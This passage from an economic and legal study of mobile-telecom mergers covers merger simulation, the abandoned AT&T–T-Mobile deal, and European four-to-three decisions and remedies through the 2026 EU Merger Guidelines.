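The new price depends on pass-through as well as pricing pressure. Pass-through is the share of a change in cost that ends up in the price, and it depends on how quickly customers leave as the price rises. To simulate a merger, an economist assumes a shape for demand, fits it to actual prices, market shares, margins and diversion ratios, and then calculates the most profitable prices once one owner sets them for both merging carriers.

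The table continues the example under two common assumptions about demand. Under linear demand, each price increase of 1 loses the same number of customers. Under constant elasticity, each price increase of 1 percent loses the same percentage of the remaining customers. Both fit the market before the merger equally well, and both assume that rivals keep their prices unchanged.

| Assumed demand | Price before | Price after, no saving | Price after, unit costs 10% lower |
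|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40.0 | 42.7 (+6.7%) | 41.5 (+3.7%) |
| Constant elasticity | 40.0 | 51.4 (+28.6%) | 46.3 (+15.7%) |

The predicted price rise from the same merger differs by a factor of about four depending on whether demand is assumed to be linear or to have constant elasticity. The merged firm passes on half of its saving of 2.4 if demand is linear, but cuts its price by more than twice the saving if elasticity is constant. The saving needed to leave the price unchanged is 22 percent in both cases, so it is more dependable than any predicted price.

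AT&T's economists simulated the merger in 15 local areas, assuming linear demand and taking costs from an engineering model of the networks. They concluded that by 2015, prices adjusted for better quality would be 3.8 to 9.4 percent lower with the merger than without it.

The FCC's staff found serious mistakes. The engineering model added new cells evenly across each area instead of putting them where the traffic was. This left congestion that the model relieved with expensive extra antennas, which inflated the separate firms' costs more than the merged firm's. The two models also contradicted each other. The engineers assumed heavy traffic, which made the separate networks costly to expand. Given those costs, the economists' model predicted that AT&T would sell less service in 2014 and 2015 without the merger than it had in 2011. AT&T itself assumed that its network could carry more traffic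 at no extra cost when sales were that low.

When the staff corrected the placement of cells and one assumption about how many AT&T customers would have 4G phones, the predicted price falls became rises of 1 percent in 2014 and 0.7 percent in 2015. When they used their own estimates of diversion, margins and savings, and made no adjustment for quality, the average predicted rise was 7.1 percent in 2012 and 6 percent in 2015. They still predicted price rises after putting several of AT&T's assumptions back in.

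The direction of the staff's result is therefore more convincing than its size. The staff kept AT&T's assumption of linear demand and acknowledged that the model did not fit the deal very well. In the model, the merged firm kept selling both brands, but AT&T planned to close T-Mobile's plans to new customers. Verizon and Sprint might then have raised their prices too, because some of their customers would have lost their second choice.

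### Collusion among three

Those calculations assume that each carrier sets its prices independently. A merger can also make it easier for the remaining carriers to collude.

Suppose carriers could earn a combined profit of 1,200 a year by not competing. Four equal carriers would get 300 each. If one undercut the others, it could take nearly all of the 1,200 for a year, until a price war left everyone with no profit. It would gain nearly 900 once and lose 300 in every later year. Three carriers would get 400 each, so one that undercut the others would gain nearly 800 once and lose 400 in every later year. If a carrier values each year's profit at 70 percent of the previous year's, its future losses are worth 700 with four carriers and 933 with three. It would therefore undercut its rivals if there were four carriers, but not if there were three.

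The Justice Department argued that mobile service suited this kind of coordination. Carriers publish their prices, so rivals notice a cut quickly. Most customers are too small to bargain, and newcomers need years to build a network. The department also thought T-Mobile was the carrier most likely to disrupt any coordination. In late 2010, T-Mobile's managers had planned "disruptive pricing", which its chief executive defined as a plan that Verizon and AT&T could not match, and they hoped to raise its market share to 17 percent.

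But the three remaining carriers would have differed greatly in size. The merged firm would have had about 132 million connections and Sprint about 53 million. A small carrier has more customers to win by undercutting its rivals and less to lose in a price war, so Sprint might have refused to collude. The department did not quantify the risk of collusion, and the simulations left it out.

### Weighing the efficiencies

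An authority usually counts a cost saving or quality gain only if the firms show that they need the merger to achieve it, that others can verify it, and that customers would benefit. AT&T made its main claims in *Description of Transaction, Public Interest Showing, and Related Demonstrations* (2011), which it filed with the FCC a month after the deal.

AT&T said it was running out of capacity because its data traffic had grown by 8,000 percent in three years. T-Mobile's masts stood between AT&T's, so adding them would divide crowded cells and let AT&T reuse the same frequencies more often. The firms could also stop running duplicate control channels, which would free 4.8 to 10 MHz of spectrum. Pooling their voice channels would reduce blocked calls, much as one queue served by four ticket agents moves faster than two queues served by two agents each. AT&T also promised to extend LTE, the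 main 4G technology, to 97 percent of Americans instead of about 80 percent.

These engineering effects are real, and the FCC's staff mainly disputed their size and whether AT&T needed a merger to get them. The staff checked the sites one by one and found that in nearly every year to 2016, T-Mobile would supply fewer useful sites than AT&T was already building annually. AT&T had based its estimate on San Francisco, one of its most congested markets. The staff also refused to count T-Mobile customers' access to AT&T's phones and plans as a benefit, since anyone who wanted those could already switch to AT&T. They accepted that ending roaming charges between the two firms would probably lower prices, but AT&T had not estimated by how much.

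AT&T replied that the FCC staff were wrong to assume it would extend LTE to rural areas even without the merger (Converge Digest's *AT&T Blasts FCC's Staff Report* (2011)). A firm knows its investment plans better than a regulator does, but while it is seeking approval, it also has a reason to plan only modest investment without the merger.

The headline figure was a total saving of more than $39 billion, or about $3 billion a year from the third year. The annual saving is roughly $1.90 a month for each of the merged firm's connections, or 4 percent of its revenue. Even if all of it had reduced the cost of serving each customer, it would not have offset pricing pressure of more than 5 percent. Some of the saving would have been on fixed costs, which do not affect the most profitable price in the short run.

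### What would happen without the merger

Every earlier step compares the merger with an alternative, usually the current market. If one of the firms is about to close, the current market is the wrong comparison, because the number of carriers will fall anyway. American merger guidelines therefore allow a failing-firm defence. The firms must show that one of them will soon be unable to pay its debts, could not recover through bankruptcy, and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less.

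T-Mobile was far from failing. In 2010 it earned about $5.4 billion before taxes and depreciation on revenue of $21.3 billion. AT&T argued instead that T-Mobile was declining and would soon matter less. It had lost customers for two years in a growing market, it lacked spectrum for LTE, and its business was "stuck in the middle" between the larger carriers and the cheap regional ones. Its German parent, Deutsche Telekom, had said that T-Mobile must "fund its future itself".

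A forecast like this can decide a case even if nobody expects the firm to close. In the worked example, if B were going to lose so much appeal that diversion fell from 0.25 to 0.15, a 10 percent cost saving would cancel the pressure on A's price.

The FCC's staff did not accept the "bleak short-term outlook" for T-Mobile. The company's share had fallen only from 12 to 11 percent, and its fastest network, an upgraded form of 3G, already reached 195 million people at speeds similar to AT&T's. The Justice Department relied on documents the firms had written before they had a merger to defend. In January 2010 AT&T's staff had called T-Mobile the "more immediate threat", and T-Mobile's managers had drawn up their recovery plan only months before the deal.

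### The break-up fee and T-Mobile's recovery

No judge or regulator ruled on the merger. On 22 November 2011 the FCC's chairman moved to send it to a hearing, and the firms withdrew their applications the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service. They abandoned the deal on 19 December.

When the merger failed, the contract required AT&T to pay Deutsche Telekom $3 billion in cash, which Deutsche Telekom used to reduce its debt. T-Mobile got spectrum in 128 local areas, including 12 of the 20 largest, and the right to roam on AT&T's 3G network for more than seven years. With roaming, T-Mobile's fast service could reach 280 million people, up from 230 million. The Washington Times (2011) valued the spectrum at about $1 billion.

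AT&T had told the court there was "no reason to expect a change" in T-Mobile's weak position. The two companies that knew most about the business made that prediction, but T-Mobile's revival over the next two years proved it wrong.

Blocking a sale does not guarantee that the fourth carrier will recover. T-Mobile got spectrum and roaming from AT&T only because the contract included them, and they fixed two of the weaknesses that the firms had described. T-Mobile also gained customers and spectrum by merging with MetroPCS in 2013. Sprint got no such help and never recovered in the same way. In 2020 a federal judge accepted that it was unlikely to remain a strong national competitor.

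An authority can still learn from the recovery which evidence to distrust. A carrier may lose customers for two years because it is badly managed, which new owners or managers can change. A parent company that says it will stop investing may change its mind once it cannot sell the carrier. A lack of spectrum or coverage is more serious, but a regulator can help with both.

### The operators' objection

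Carriers object that these tests measure short-term prices and miss investment, which they say matters more to customers. The consultancy Frontier Economics made this case in GSMA's *European mobile network operator mergers* (2014). Between 2004 and 2014, carriers' average revenue per minute in the EU fell by 63 percent. Lower profit margins would explain a fall of only about 10 percent, so Frontier attributed most of the rest to the move from 2G to 3G networks. A merger that brought the next technology sooner could therefore leave customers better off even if it raised prices slightly.

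Frontier's figures imply that unit costs fell by about 58 percent, far more than any merger is likely to raise prices. But they do not show that costs fall faster with three carriers than with four. Frontier also treats competition as only squeezing margins, though competition may be why carriers install new technology. The Justice Department argued that it was, citing AT&T's response to T-Mobile. T-Mobile was first to sell phones for the upgraded 3G network, and an AT&T employee wrote in January 2011 that "we added them in reaction to potential loss of speed claims".

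In the worked example, extra investment would have to make the merged firm's unit costs 22 percent lower to keep the price at 40. If the merger made costs fall 3 percent a year faster than they otherwise would, that would take about eight years, roughly one generation of mobile technology by Frontier's estimate. Customers would pay more in the meantime, though they might also get a faster network.

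A longer version of the study, GSMA's *Assessing the case for in-country mobile consolidation* (2015), summarises the European Commission's reply. The Commission considered the promised gains hard to verify. It thought that most were fixed-cost savings that carriers would not pass on to customers, and that carriers could get much of the benefit by sharing networks.

An authority using this method can count better quality. AT&T's economists converted stronger signals into an equivalent price cut and included it in their simulation. The FCC's staff rejected this estimate because AT&T had studied only four large cities, had not supplied the underlying data, and had made an arithmetic error that overstated the effect on customer departures by about 20 percent. The merging firms bear the burden of proving such benefits, as Frontier complained, but they also hold the network plans and cost data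 needed to prove them.

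## European decisions on four-to-three mergers since 2012

AT&T and T-Mobile gave up their merger before any court or regulator had ruled on it, but European authorities have ruled on several similar mergers. Between 2012 and 2024, carriers in eight countries proposed nine mergers that would have cut the number of carriers in a country from four to three. The authorities approved seven, six of them with conditions, and blocked one. The firms withdrew the other when they saw that it would probably be blocked.

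### The legal test

The European Commission approves a merger without conditions if it does not expect the merger to "significantly impede effective competition". Otherwise, the firms may offer remedies, which are changes to the deal that would preserve competition, and the Commission may prohibit the merger if the remedies are inadequate. Unlike the US Department of Justice, it can do this without first persuading a judge. Firms that disagree must challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which usually takes years.

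The test dates from 2004. Before then, EU law asked whether a merger would create or strengthen a dominant position, which left a gap in markets with a few large firms. Suppose four carriers have 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of customers, and the two smallest merge. The new firm has 35 percent, less than the leader, so it is hard to call dominant. Prices may still rise, because the two firms no longer compete with each other and their rivals face less pressure. The 2004 test allows the Commission to object to such a merger even if it does not expect the remaining carriers to collude.

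Most of the cases below fell into this gap.

| Country | Year | Parties | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2012 | Hutchison (Three), Orange | Approved | Wholesale access for resellers, spectrum for an entrant |
| Ireland | 2014 | Hutchison (Three), Telefónica (O2) | Approved | Network capacity for two resellers, option on spectrum |
| Germany | 2014 | Telefónica (O2), E-Plus | Approved | Up to 30% of network capacity for resellers, spectrum and roaming for an entrant |
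| Denmark | 2015 | Telia, Telenor | Withdrawn | Offers judged inadequate |
| UK | 2016 | Hutchison (Three), Telefónica (O2) | Prohibited | Offers judged inadequate |
| Italy | 2016 | Hutchison (3 Italia), Wind | Approved | Spectrum, sites and roaming for a new carrier, Iliad |
| Netherlands | 2018 | T-Mobile, Tele2 | Approved | None |
| Spain | 2024 | Orange, MásMóvil | Approved | Spectrum for Digi, option on roaming |
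| UK | 2024 | Vodafone, Three | Approved | Binding investment plan, temporary price and wholesale terms |

The Commission decided all of these except the last, which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided after Britain had left the EU. The CMA applied a similar national test, a "substantial lessening of competition".

### Capacity for resellers in Austria, Ireland and Germany

In its first three decisions, the Commission let each merger proceed if the merged carrier opened its network to resellers. It hoped the resellers would replace some of the lost competition, and it gave them or another firm a chance to obtain spectrum and become a carrier later.

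In Austria, Hutchison promised to sell up to 16 resellers wholesale access to as much as 30 percent of its network's capacity over ten years. It could not complete the merger until it had signed up the first reseller, the cable company UPC. It also offered to sell some 2.6 GHz spectrum to a new entrant, which could combine it with frequencies that the Austrian regulator planned to reserve for a new entrant in its 2013 auction. No new entrant applied for the reserved frequencies, and the three remaining carriers bought all the spectrum in the auction for about €2 billion.

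UPC, the reseller on which the Commission had made the merger conditional, launched its mobile service only in late 2014, about two years after the decision. Austrian authorities later found that prices had risen in the meantime. HoT, the reseller that did most to disrupt the market, launched in January 2015 in the shops of the discount grocer Hofer. A former head of Orange Austria had set up the company behind it. HoT used T-Mobile's network, so it did not depend directly on the access that Hutchison had promised, though the promise may have made T-Mobile more willing to offer good terms. T-Mobile bought UPC's Austrian business in 2018, ending UPC's independence.

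A reseller that pays for each gigabyte its customers use cannot cut its prices very far. The Commission therefore wanted resellers in Ireland and Germany to buy a share of the network's capacity for a fixed payment. For example, if the wholesale price were €0.60 per gigabyte and customers used 10 gigabytes a month, each customer would cost the reseller €6 a month, and it would lose money on any plan priced below that. If the reseller instead paid €30 million a month for enough capacity to serve 10 million customers, each new customer would add nothing to its network bill until the capacity was full, so it would have a strong reason to cut prices to fill it.

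This arrangement also puts the risk on the reseller. With 10 million customers, the fixed payment comes to €3 per customer, but with 4 million it comes to €7.50. The reseller needs 5 million customers to do as well as it did under the old terms. The remedy therefore suits a firm that already has many customers or is confident of attracting them.

The two buyers of network capacity in Ireland were UPC, now Virgin Media, and the phone retailer Carphone Warehouse, which launched iD Mobile in 2015. Virgin Media could sell mobile service to its broadband customers and has stayed in the market. Carphone Warehouse closed iD Mobile in Ireland in 2018 after attracting too few customers. Neither firm took up its option on spectrum, so Ireland still has three carriers.

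### How a German reseller became a carrier

The German remedy took nine years to produce a fourth carrier. Telefónica's purchase of E-Plus, for about €8.6 billion, combined the third and fourth carriers. Before completing it, Telefónica had to sell 20 percent of the merged network's capacity to one or more resellers, with an option on a further 10 percent. Drillisch, an established reseller, took all of the first 20 percent. Telefónica also had to offer spectrum and national roaming to a firm that wanted to build its own network.

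In 2017 Drillisch combined with 1&1, the broadband business of United Internet. In 2019 it bid €1.07 billion in Germany's 5G auction and won 70 MHz. It then leased more spectrum from Telefónica under the 2014 commitments. In 2021 Drillisch, by then renamed 1&1, signed a roaming contract with Telefónica.

The commitments required supervision for much longer than the Commission's original review lasted. In 2019 the Commission formally accused Telefónica of failing to offer other resellers 4G access on the terms it had promised. 1&1 and Telefónica also disputed wholesale prices for years. Telefónica had little to gain from helping a reseller become its competitor.

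1&1 was supposed to have 1,000 antenna sites working by the end of 2022 but had only a handful. It blamed Vantage Towers, a mast company partly owned by Vodafone, and complained to the German competition authority. It launched its mobile network in December 2023. By then it had agreed to move its roaming from Telefónica to Vodafone, and the change took effect in 2024.

1&1 is a carrier in the sense that it holds licences and runs a network, and by the end of 2025 it had moved its roughly 12 million mobile customers onto that network. But its antennas then reached only about a quarter of German households. Elsewhere its customers use the network of Vodafone, a rival. 1&1 also has no low-band spectrum of its own, which makes national coverage expensive.

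The German remedy did more than the Austrian and Irish ones, probably because Drillisch bought a large share of capacity in a country of more than 80 million people and United Internet had the money and broadband customers to support a network. The Commission could not have been sure of either advantage in 2014, because Drillisch did not combine with 1&1 until three years later.

### The mergers that failed in Denmark and Britain

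Under Vestager, who became competition commissioner in November 2014, the Commission stopped accepting capacity for resellers as a sufficient remedy. The first case was in Denmark, where Telia and Telenor, the second- and third-largest carriers, already shared a radio network and wanted to merge the rest of their businesses. The merger would have created the country's largest carrier. The Commission wanted a remedy that would bring in a new fourth carrier, and the firms withdrew in September 2015 when they could not satisfy the Commission.

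Denmark kept its four carriers, though one has since changed hands. Telia left the country in 2024 by selling its Danish business to Norlys, an energy and broadband company that did not have a mobile network, so its exit did not remove a competitor. An authority that refuses a merger hopes this kind of buyer will exist.

In the larger British case, Hutchison, the owner of Three, had agreed to buy O2 from Telefónica for up to £10.25 billion. The Commission prohibited the purchase in May 2016 because Three and O2 competed closely and Three had often been first with new offers, such as 4G at no extra charge. It also objected that the merger would leave resellers with one fewer network to choose from.

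The third reason was that British carriers shared network sites in pairs, Three with EE and O2 with Vodafone. The merged firm would have belonged to both partnerships and known both rivals' plans. It could have favoured one partnership and let the other decline, leaving EE or Vodafone with a worse network. The Commission thought this would weaken competition from both rivals.

Hutchison offered to sell network capacity to one or two resellers and to sell O2's half share in the reseller Tesco Mobile. The Commission said these firms would still depend on the merged carrier's network and could not compete on network quality. The CMA had told the Commission that, short of a prohibition, the only suitable remedy was to sell either Three's or O2's network business. Such a sale would have defeated the main purpose of the merger.

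Neither O2 nor Three got much stronger by itself. In 2021 O2 combined with Virgin Media, a cable company with no mobile network, which created a larger firm without reducing the number of carriers. Three found no such partner and remained one of the two weaker carriers.

### The CK Telecoms judgments

Hutchison challenged the 2016 prohibition through its subsidiary CK Telecoms. The case concerned how much the Commission has to prove when a merger does not create a dominant firm. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the decision in May 2020. On appeal, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in July 2023 and sent the case back to the General Court.

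| Question | General Court, 2020 | Court of Justice, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely must the harm be? | A "strong probability" | More likely than not |
| What must the Commission show if no firm becomes dominant? | Both the loss of important competition between the merging firms and less pressure on their rivals | Either may be enough, depending on the case |
| When is a firm an "important competitive force"? | When it stands out from its rivals, for example by very aggressive pricing | When it matters more to competition than its market share suggests |
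| How closely must the merging firms compete? | Particularly closely | No special degree of closeness |
| Who must prove cost savings? | The Commission must allow for some savings that every merger brings | The merging firms must prove all savings |

The first row matters most when the evidence is mixed. If the Commission thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a merger will significantly harm competition, it could prohibit the merger under the 2023 standard but probably not under the General Court's 2020 standard. Forecasts of a market several years ahead are rarely certain, so the 2020 standard would have allowed many more mergers.

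The rule on who competes closely would have had a similar effect. In a country with four carriers that sell much the same service, each competes with all the others to some extent. The General Court thought that this ordinary closeness did not prove much, since otherwise the Commission could object to any four-to-three merger. Its concern was reasonable, because a test that every merger in an industry fails amounts to setting a target number of carriers.

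The Court of Justice replied that the law is meant to catch mergers that harm competition, even without a dominant firm, and that the General Court's conditions would have let some of these mergers through. The General Court had also faulted the Commission for measuring upward pricing pressure without subtracting the cost savings from the merger. The Court of Justice disagreed because it saw no basis for assuming that all mergers save costs.

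The Court of Justice ruled only that the General Court had applied the wrong standards, not that Three and O2 should have been kept apart. By then O2 had a different partner, so the original deal was over. The judgment mattered more for later cases, because it left the Commission nearly as free to object to four-to-three mergers as it had thought it was in 2016.

### A new fourth carrier in Italy

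Four months after blocking the British merger, the Commission let Hutchison merge its Italian carrier with Wind. The decisions differed because of the remedies. In Italy, Hutchison and Wind's owner, VimpelCom, agreed to give a new carrier what it needed to enter the market, and they had already found a buyer in Iliad, the owner of Free Mobile in France.

Iliad paid €450 million for 35 MHz of paired spectrum in four bands, including 900 MHz. It could also buy or share several thousand of the merged firm's mast sites and use that firm's network for at least five years while it built its own. The merging firms could give this up because together they had more spectrum and sites than they needed. The remedy was meant to bring the number of carriers back to four.

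The entrant, Iliad, launched on time in May 2018, 21 months after the decision, offering 30 gigabytes of data and unlimited calls for €5.99 a month. It had a million customers within two months. Later that year, Italy reserved part of the 700 MHz band for it in an auction, and Iliad spent almost €1.2 billion on 5G licences overall. By late 2025 it had more than 12 million mobile subscribers.

Iliad had several advantages over 1&1. It bought spectrum and access to sites in one package instead of starting as a reseller, and it owned low-band frequencies from the start. It had also entered the French market in much the same way six years earlier. The Commission knew all this before it approved the merger, whereas in Germany it had to hope that a capable reseller would decide to build a network.

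It is less clear that Italy will keep four carriers. Iliad, which the Commission had brought in to preserve that number, offered to combine with Vodafone's Italian business in 2022 and again in late 2023. Vodafone rejected both proposals and sold the business to Swisscom, the owner of the broadband company Fastweb. Fastweb did not run a national mobile network, so the sale again left the number of carriers unchanged. In 2025, Iliad and the former monopoly, TIM, discussed a combination that would have reduced the number to three.

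The industry sees Italy as an example of the harm caused by having too many carriers. Federica Meta (2026), in *Gsma*, reported the trade association's view that Italy is an anomaly in Europe and that countries with three carriers invest more, have faster networks and keep prices stable. Italian prices are among the lowest in Europe, and carriers there have struggled to make money. Whether this means the remedy failed depends on its purpose. The Commission wanted to prevent a merger from raising prices, and Iliad did that very effectively, but the Commission did not try to ensure that all four carriers could earn enough to pay for their next networks.

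### No conditions in the Netherlands

The Netherlands encouraged a fourth carrier by reserving low-band spectrum for newcomers in its 2012 auction. Tele2, until then a reseller, bought some of it and launched a 4G network in 2015. In December 2017 it agreed to merge with T-Mobile, the third-largest carrier.

The Commission opened a full investigation but approved the merger without conditions in November 2018. Tele2 had about 5 percent of the market, and the merged firm would have about 25 percent, still behind KPN and VodafoneZiggo. On those figures, the HHI would rise by about 200 points (2 × 20 × 5). The Commission concluded that Tele2 was likely to matter less in future and that losing it as a competitor would not have a significant effect.

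The Dutch decision is the best evidence that the Commission considered more than the number of carriers. Tele2 and Three both had low prices and a reputation for disruption. But Three was an established carrier whose merger with O2 would have created the market leader, while Tele2's merger strengthened a weak third carrier.

The Commission still had to predict how Tele2 would develop, as the FCC's staff had to predict how T-Mobile would. Tele2 had run its 4G network for only three years, which is little time to judge an entrant when mobile networks take most of a decade to pay for themselves. If authorities approve the sale of a small entrant because it is still small, firms may also come to see reserved spectrum as something to develop for a while and then sell.

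### Spectrum for Digi in Spain

Spain's fourth carrier, MásMóvil, had grown with the help of a merger remedy. When Orange bought the broadband company Jazztel in 2015, the Commission made it sell part of a fibre network, which MásMóvil bought. The next year MásMóvil bought the mobile carrier Yoigo. In 2022 it agreed to combine with Orange's Spanish business in a deal worth €18.6 billion.

The Commission approved the combination of Orange and MásMóvil in February 2024, on the condition that the firms sell 60 MHz of MásMóvil's spectrum to Digi. Digi, a Romanian company, was already Spain's largest independent reseller and was growing fast by charging low prices. It paid €120 million for the spectrum and also received an option to roam on Orange's network.

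The remedy gave spectrum to Digi, which had already shown it could attract customers. Until then, Digi had depended on whatever wholesale terms Telefónica would give it. With its own spectrum and the option of a contract with Orange, it could bargain harder. It used that position to sign a long agreement with Telefónica for roaming and network sharing, and left Orange's offer unused. The offer may still have been worth a lot to Digi, since Telefónica had to beat it.

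Digi had about seven million mobile lines in Spain by late 2025 and still relied heavily on Telefónica's network. All the spectrum it bought is mid-band (1,800 MHz, 2,100 MHz and 3.5 GHz), so covering the whole country on its own would be very expensive. Unlike the Italian remedy, which included low-band spectrum and sites, the Spanish one left Digi to find most of its coverage elsewhere. Strengthening an existing competitor was quicker and less risky for the Commission than creating a new one, but Spain now has three full national carriers and a fourth firm that is somewhere between a reseller and a carrier.

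The Spanish cases also show that an authority may have to help a smaller competitor grow more than once. The Commission helped MásMóvil to grow in 2015, allowed it to combine with Orange's Spanish business in 2024, and used some of MásMóvil's spectrum to help Digi. If Digi later wants to merge with one of the other three carriers, the Commission will face the same question a third time.

### Investment promises in Britain

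In September 2024 the CMA provisionally found that the merger of Vodafone and Three would raise prices for tens of millions of customers and worsen terms for resellers. In December it approved the merger on the basis of promises about the merged firm's own conduct, rather than asking the companies to sell assets to a new carrier.

Vodafone and Three had said they would invest £11 billion over ten years. The CMA made their joint network plan binding for eight years, with annual progress reports and supervision by the CMA and Ofcom. For the first three years, the merged firm must also keep certain tariffs available at or below set prices and offer resellers wholesale contracts on pre-agreed terms. The merger took effect on 31 May 2025.

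The two sets of promises are meant to work one after the other. A merger immediately raises the incentive to increase prices, but a better network takes years to build. The price and wholesale terms protect customers during those years. After that, the CMA expects the improved network to put enough pressure on EE and O2 to keep prices down without further controls.

The weakness in this reasoning is that the temporary terms expire in 2028, about five years before the network plan ends, so the merged firm could then raise prices while much of the promised network was still missing. The CMA evidently thought enough of the plan would be complete by then, and it scheduled most of the difficult integration work early.

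The £11 billion investment comes to about £3.40 per customer a month, spread over ten years and roughly 27 million customers. Vodafone and Three would have invested a large part of that separately, so the merger adds only the difference between the £11 billion and what they would have spent, together with any saving from no longer building two networks in the same places. The CMA accepted that the merged network would be better than either separate one, though nobody can now observe how the separate networks would have developed.

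Competition authorities have usually preferred to make firms sell something, because a sale needs little supervision once it is complete, while a promise to invest needs years of checking. If technology or demand changes, the merged firm may have good reasons to change its plan, and Ofcom will have to decide whether it is adapting or backing out. But the CMA avoided having to find a newcomer willing to build a network, the difficulty that undid many of the earlier remedies.

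The CMA also had to address mast sharing, which had worried the Commission in 2016, because Vodafone shared sites with O2, and Three with EE. Vodafone and Three agreed to sell nearly 79 MHz of spectrum to O2's owner, Virgin Media O2, for £343 million and to extend the sharing arrangement with it. These agreements gave the remaining rival most exposed to the merger a better network and a reason not to oppose the merger.

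Britain let Three merge with Vodafone eight years after the Commission had blocked its merger with O2. This was partly because Three and Vodafone had both become weak, and partly because the CMA was willing to accept promised investment as a remedy for the loss of competition. The Commission had not accepted such a remedy from Hutchison.

### Dividing SFR among its rivals

France may be the next country to go from four carriers to three. In June 2026 Bouygues, Iliad and Orange agreed to buy most of their rival SFR for €20.35 billion and divide it between them, after SFR's owner rejected their €17 billion offer the previous October. SFR had lost customers for years, and its parent company, Altice France, had restructured a very large debt in 2025. The case went to the French competition authority in July, and the review is expected to take at least 18 months, so a decision before 2028 is unlikely.

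The October 2025 offer for SFR would enlarge all three remaining French carriers, whereas in a normal merger one rival absorbs the other. Bouygues was to take 43 percent of the assets by value, Free 30 percent and Orange 27 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that Orange has 34 percent of customers, SFR 24, Bouygues 22 and Free 20. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is then 2,616. It would rise to 3,672 if Bouygues bought all of SFR, and to about 3,420 if SFR's customers were divided in the same proportions as the assets.

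The division would therefore leave three carriers closer in size than a sale to one rival would, with shares of 40, 32 and 27 percent. More equal shares help if the main danger is one very large firm, but they may also make tacit collusion easier. The French authority has reason to take that risk seriously, having fined Orange, SFR and Bouygues in 2005.

The buyers also have to agree on who gets which customers, frequencies and masts, which requires them to exchange detailed information. Many customers and sites may then need temporary arrangements between carriers for years. An authority that approves the deal would probably want to limit how long these arrangements last.

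In 2025 Vodafone and Digi divided the mobile business of Telekom Romania. Vodafone took the contract customers, and Digi took the prepaid customers and some spectrum and masts. The deal reduced the number of carriers in Romania from four to three, as breaking up SFR would in France. But Telekom Romania was by far the smallest of the four, while SFR has millions more customers and a national network that carries a large share of French traffic.

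Iliad's position has changed most. It entered France in 2012 and Italy in 2018 because the authorities wanted a fourth carrier, and it became known for charging less than its competitors. It is now one of the three buyers of SFR, so it has an interest in having fewer carriers.

If the French authority wants a remedy, the earlier cases suggest that a newcomer would need low-band spectrum, sites, roaming and enough money to wait several years for a profit. SFR's assets could supply the spectrum and sites, but the three buyers would then not get those assets, and they might abandon the deal if they had to give up too many. Resellers would be easier to find, though the results in Austria and Ireland are not very encouraging.

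### The 2026 Merger Guidelines

On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new Merger Guidelines for applying the test to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. They replace those from 2004 and 2008. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) reports that Germany and France had pushed for the changes. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026), the Commission also drew on 2024 reports by former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, who had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

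The changes that matter most to carriers concern scale and investment. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists guidance on when a merger that increases a firm's size may help competition and how to tell it from one that creates harmful market power. The Commission will also examine a merger's effects on investment and innovation in more detail and count benefits that take longer to appear. Where relevant, it treats resilience as something firms can compete on.

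The outcome of a mobile merger case could depend on how long the authority allows for benefits to appear. Suppose a merger makes customers pay €1 a month more for four years, then gives them a network worth an extra €2 a month to them for the next four. Each customer loses €48 and later gains €96. An authority that looks only four years ahead counts only the loss. If it looks eight years ahead, it counts a net gain of €48 if the network is certain to appear, but an expected net gain of zero if the chance is 50 percent, and less once it discounts the later years. Under the 2004 guidelines, authorities could already consider efficiencies but gave them less weight the later they came.

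Oren (2026) writes in *EU rewrites merger rules to build global corporate champions* that cost savings may count even where a merger reduces the number of competitors, but that firms must still support them with verifiable evidence, much as AT&T had to before the FCC's staff in 2011. In the example, a longer horizon helps only if the firms can persuade the Commission that the chance of a better network is well above 50 percent.

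The Commission's list of main changes does not set a minimum or preferred number of competitors. The Commission has said it will keep blocking deals that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense. The guidelines can change how the Commission weighs evidence, but not the legal test, which is in the 2004 regulation, or the Court of Justice's interpretation of it in CK Telecoms. A carrier could go to court if the Commission ignored the guidelines without a good reason.

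The language about global scale is less useful to carriers than it sounds. According to Oren, the Commission may consider international competition where markets are global, as in aerospace and semiconductors. Mobile markets remain national, because a French customer cannot buy mobile service from a carrier that has no network in France. A European carrier could become much larger by merging with one in another country, without removing a competitor from either. Such a merger would save money on equipment, software and management, but little on masts, which account for most of the savings promised by four-to-three mergers.

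Connect Europe's *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe’s competitiveness ambitions into economic reality* welcomed the change on behalf of the large telecoms operators but said that "the real test starts now". The association wants decisions that give real weight to scale and investment. But BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, concluded in a report that EU rules are not preventing mergers and that consolidation is unlikely to bring more investment, innovation or competition, according to Telecompaper's *Berec report finds EU telco consolidation unlikely to boost investment*. Connect Europe's members would gain from mergers, while BEREC's members supervise the carriers and tend to favour competition.

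The Commission's record gives some support to BEREC's position. It has approved over 99 percent of past mergers in all industries, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), and it approved six of the eight four-to-three mobile mergers it reviewed in these years. But those eight do not include mergers that carriers never proposed because they expected a refusal or an expensive remedy. Carriers may propose some of these under the new guidelines.

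The French authority will apply French law to the SFR case, the largest one pending. The Commission's guidelines describe how the Commission assesses mergers notified to it, so they will not directly govern this case. The French authority may well take account of the Commission's new approach to investment, but it does not have to.

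## The T-Mobile–Sprint merger and the attempt to replace the lost carrier

T-Mobile and Sprint, the third- and fourth-largest American carriers, agreed in April 2018 to merge in a deal worth about $26 billion. The Department of Justice approved the merger on the condition that DISH, a satellite television company that owned unused mobile licences, buy part of Sprint's business and build a new national network. The department found DISH to replace Sprint, arranged for it to acquire customers and use a rival's network, and secured a court order requiring it to build its own. DISH met its main construction deadline but attracted few customers to the network, and in 2025 its parent, EchoStar, agreed to sell most of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX.

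### The case for merging

T-Mobile and Sprint mainly argued that they could build a much better 5G network together. T-Mobile had low-band spectrum at 600 MHz for coverage, and Sprint had a large amount of mid-band spectrum at 2.5 GHz for capacity.

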